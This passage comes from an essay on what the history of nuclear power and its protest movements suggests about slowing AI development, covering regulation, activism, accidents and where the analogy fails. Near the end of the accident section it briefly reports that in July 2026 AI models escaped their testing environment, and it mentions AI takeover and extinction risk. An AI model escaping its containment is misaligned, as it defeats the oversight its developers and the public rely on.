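Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts concludes the opposite, that "technological development is not inevitable" and political decisions can determine whether a country uses a technology. His best evidence is a comparison of countries. France adopted its nuclear program in the 1970s without a public or parliamentary debate and now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and their government had closed all four of the country's plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum. The two countries are neighbors and could buy the same reactors, so politics must explain much of the difference.

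The American case is better evidence that a technology can stall than that anyone can stall it deliberately, because no vote or law stopped nuclear construction nationally. Utilities lost interest in new plants when demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive, and rising costs kept them away.

Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa draws broader lessons in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. He thinks social norms work best when regulators can enforce them. No chief executive would propose building a reactor that broke the safety rules, and he wants people to see unlicensed work on dangerous AI in the same way. He admits that norms will be harder to establish in AI, where many researchers have already invested their careers.

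Some of his nuclear history is shaky. He writes that safety oversight raised the cost of American plants tenfold, but Bernard Cohen estimated only a fourfold increase, and even he attributed to regulation some costs that came from inflation and bad management. He also argues that limiting a technology's use slows its improvement, because companies learn by building. But the MIT study of construction costs found that American reactor builders mostly got worse with practice. Stricter rules may explain part of that, but nobody can assume that more orders would have made reactors cheap.

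Korzekwa suggests that regulators lean toward caution because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something good. The AEC, which also had to promote reactors, did not lean toward caution when it approved the Detroit plant in 1956. A regulator's caution depends on the job Congress gives it, which matters when designing an agency for AI.

His own biggest doubt is how strongly anyone was tempted to build the missing plants, since much of the benefit of nuclear power was cleaner air, which no company could sell. He expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily. This is probably the most serious objection to using reactors as a precedent, because the American slowdown happened when buyers had stopped wanting reactors, while AI companies and their investors are still spending more each year.

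### Protest and its allies

Supporters of protest often cite campaigns that combined protest with official pressure. Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* describes one in Zeewolde, a Dutch town where Meta wanted to build a 200-megawatt data center. Residents petitioned, and 20 activists occupied the council building days before the vote. The council approved the project, but the national government owned part of the land, and both chambers of parliament urged ministers to use its ownership. Truthout counts the result as one of the movement's clearest victories.

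Shoreham ended similarly. The company kept building through the protests and gave up only after the county and the state turned against the plant. Protesters seem to do best when they win over someone with the legal power to block a project or control over its funding.

Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a 2022 essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their time and money), notes that nuclear power had similar public support in France, West Germany, Finland and the United States. French opponents had no large coalition or political party behind them, and they failed to stop new plants. The essay is too generous in counting the United States as a success for the movement, but its point about France is more convincing.

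Judging how much credit protesters deserve in any one case is a separate problem. Their credit depends on how much they raised the chance of the outcome, but we can observe only the outcome. A canceled plant may have been just as likely to be canceled without protest. The first halt at Seabrook would very probably have happened even if the Clamshell Alliance had never formed, while Shoreham might well have opened if Long Islanders had been indifferent. Hindsight can also lead people to give protesters too little credit, because a project that opponents stop early can look afterward as if it never had a chance.

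Campaigners who worry mainly about superintelligence have few allies so far. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* criticizes major AI safety organizations because almost none has tried to build a coalition. It also reports that only a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a planned march on Washington. At least 65,000 people marched there against nuclear power in May 1979, but that was soon after the Three Mile Island accident.

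### Whether a mass movement would help

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks AI safety organizations should not try to build a movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues that a movement needs a fixed demand, while the rules that would reduce AI risk keep changing with the technology. If campaigners had rallied people around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, the demand would already be useless. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht expects such a movement to drift toward easier causes, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of big companies.

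He also worries that if rich donors build a movement, officials can dismiss even real anger as manufactured. He thinks the Senate voted down a ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because the public opposition looked genuine. His other fear is that protesters will discredit the experts. Research on other causes suggests that radicals can help moderates when the public can tell them apart, but he doubts the public could do so with AI groups, since the radicals and moderates would share funders. He prefers narrow organizations that speak for one constituency, such as artists worried about copyright.

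Transformer's 2026 essay on the movement's need for "normies" makes the contrary case. It argues that the field left a gap by habitually working through researchers and officials, and that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals have filled it. Alex McCoy of Humans First, one of the groups behind the July data center protests, told the magazine that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever is organized will shape the result. Extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so those who campaign on it may need a coalition to be heard at all.

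The history of the nuclear movement partly supports each side. Leicht is right about drift, since many activists had moved from opposing reactors to opposing nuclear weapons by 1982. He also has a point about demands. "No nukes" worked as a slogan for fifteen years because reactors changed little between 1976 and 1989, whereas AI models change within fifteen months. But the Clamshell Alliance split over fence-cutting and a committee's decision to override the members, not over its aims.

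Seabrook offers little support for Leicht's fear about the experts. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League won its main lawsuit there after the mass arrests. The League was a separate organization, which is Leicht's condition, and it argued before judges who had to rule on a written record. An AI safety expert who advises officials lacks that protection, because an official can stop returning calls. Mothers for Peace was worried enough to leave the Abalone Alliance even though it had a formal place in the hearings.

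Narrow campaigns also had a good record. Complaints about electric bills did more damage to Seabrook's finances than complaints about reactor safety. But an opponent can fix a narrow problem and carry on, as the company building Seabrook did with the plant's seawater system. Similarly, an AI company that settles with artists over copyright will go on building the same models.

The evidence on violence favors organizing. The Clamshell Alliance's trained occupiers stayed peaceful, and the clashes came later, after a faction broke away. An open online group doesn't have that kind of control over its members, so whether Transformer's argument holds depends on what kind of movement people build.

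### One visible accident

Many people in the AI industry expect a single disaster to decide its future. Futurism, drawing on a 2026 report in The Economist, says that AI leaders fear a "Chernobyl-style event". Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, instead uses the comparison of the Hindenburg fire, which ended public interest in airships. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites statistical work that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. It concludes that the government should prevent the first big AI accident, partly by keeping the AI Safety Institute that officials reportedly planned to dismantle, but it also warns against heavy rules based on speculative fears.

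The 72 percent figure does not isolate the effect of the Three Mile Island accident. American reactor orders fell by 90 percent between 1973 and 1975, and construction starts trail orders by years, so some of the drop after 1979 would have happened without the accident. Public opinion also turned more slowly than CNAS suggests, since a lasting majority against new plants took several years to form.

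*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* raises the same doubts and attributes much of the slowdown in reactor construction to earlier trends. It argues more confidently that an accident can change the public mood, and finds that the size of an accident is a poor guide to the reaction. Earlier American accidents had killed people but drawn far less attention, and European countries' responses to Chernobyl did not match the harm each suffered from its radiation. The Three Mile Island crisis took up 40 percent of the evening news in its first week, and 36 percent of people in one poll thought it could produce a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot do.

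The essay advises people who worry about AI to prepare by finding allies, drafting policies and perhaps encouraging realistic fiction about an AI takeover. Preparation helped the anti-nuclear groups. A former Clamshell Alliance worker recalls in Waging Nonviolence (2024) that journalists and activists from around the world called the group's office, because its earlier protests had made it the group to ask. Policies and films prepared in advance are less dependable, because the critics of 1979 and *The China Syndrome* had both prepared people for a different kind of accident.

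A more useful lesson may be to collect reports of near misses, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which kinds of event they must report, following the example of nuclear power and aviation. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped their testing environment, which CNAS calls the first publicly known case of this kind. It was a near miss like the one at Davis-Besse, except that the public heard about it.

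### Where the comparison breaks down

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties and the race with the Soviet Union, while a newer, smaller group looks at reactor safety rules. Hatz lists the standard problems with such comparisons: there is only one nuclear history, nobody can rerun it without the protests or the accident, and the surviving records may be biased. Hatz still defends the comparison, because a policy that clearly would not transfer is informative too, and because the history of bold proposals makes people willing to discuss bold ones now. That defense supports using the nuclear case to find ideas, but not to predict whether protest would slow AI.

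Reactors were unusually good targets for opponents. Each one took about a decade to complete, stood in one place, and cost its owner interest every month it sat idle. A data center shares some of these traits, but the model inside it doesn't. Korzekwa points out that a building where a company trains a dangerous model may look the same as one where it updates a search engine. Several writers Hatz reviews therefore propose controlling advanced chips, which only a few companies make, the way governments control uranium. But chips don't emit radiation that would reveal where they are, and once someone publishes a trained model, others can copy it without limit. If a town blocks a data center, the company may just do the work elsewhere.

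The losses from slowing AI are also much harder to estimate. When a utility gave up a reactor, it usually burned coal instead, so researchers can multiply the missing electricity by coal's death rate. A pause on more powerful AI models would leave today's models running. The loss would be whatever the later models would have done, such as finding a drug a few years sooner, and nobody has a death rate for that. Another company's AI could also take the place of the paused one. Meigs warns that China would gain if the United States dropped out of the race, and there was no comparable worry about leaving a reactor in New Hampshire unbuilt.

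The disasters feared from nuclear power and AI differ in size. Even if every meltdown matched the AEC's worst case, a hundred reactors would kill about 265 people a year on average at Rasmussen's estimated meltdown rate, far fewer than the coal plants they could replace. Hubinger's 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade comes to 80 million expected deaths a year among eight billion people, while a one-in-a-million chance comes to 800. The case for or against slowing AI can depend entirely on that probability, and no one can measure it the way engineers could at least try to measure how often valves and pumps fail.

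Korzekwa concludes that if one AI system could endanger the whole world, a movement as successful as the anti-nuclear one would still fail. The danger from reactors grew with their number, so blocking half of them removed roughly half the danger. But France, the Soviet Union and the United States itself all kept building or running reactors, and similar success against AI could leave some countries able to build a dangerous system.

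AI companies' own leaders now ask for limits. OpenAI's leaders called in 2023 for an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and Dario Amodei asked in September 2026 for slower progress. The nuclear industry of the 1950s instead wanted Congress to protect it from the cost of an accident. Ng says that big AI companies call the technology dangerous in order to block free, open models that compete with theirs. This suspicion is reasonable, but it explains some of the requests better than others. A rule that only rich companies can afford to follow would help Anthropic and OpenAI against small rivals, but slowing development of their own most advanced models or letting outside evaluators look for problems would cost them money.
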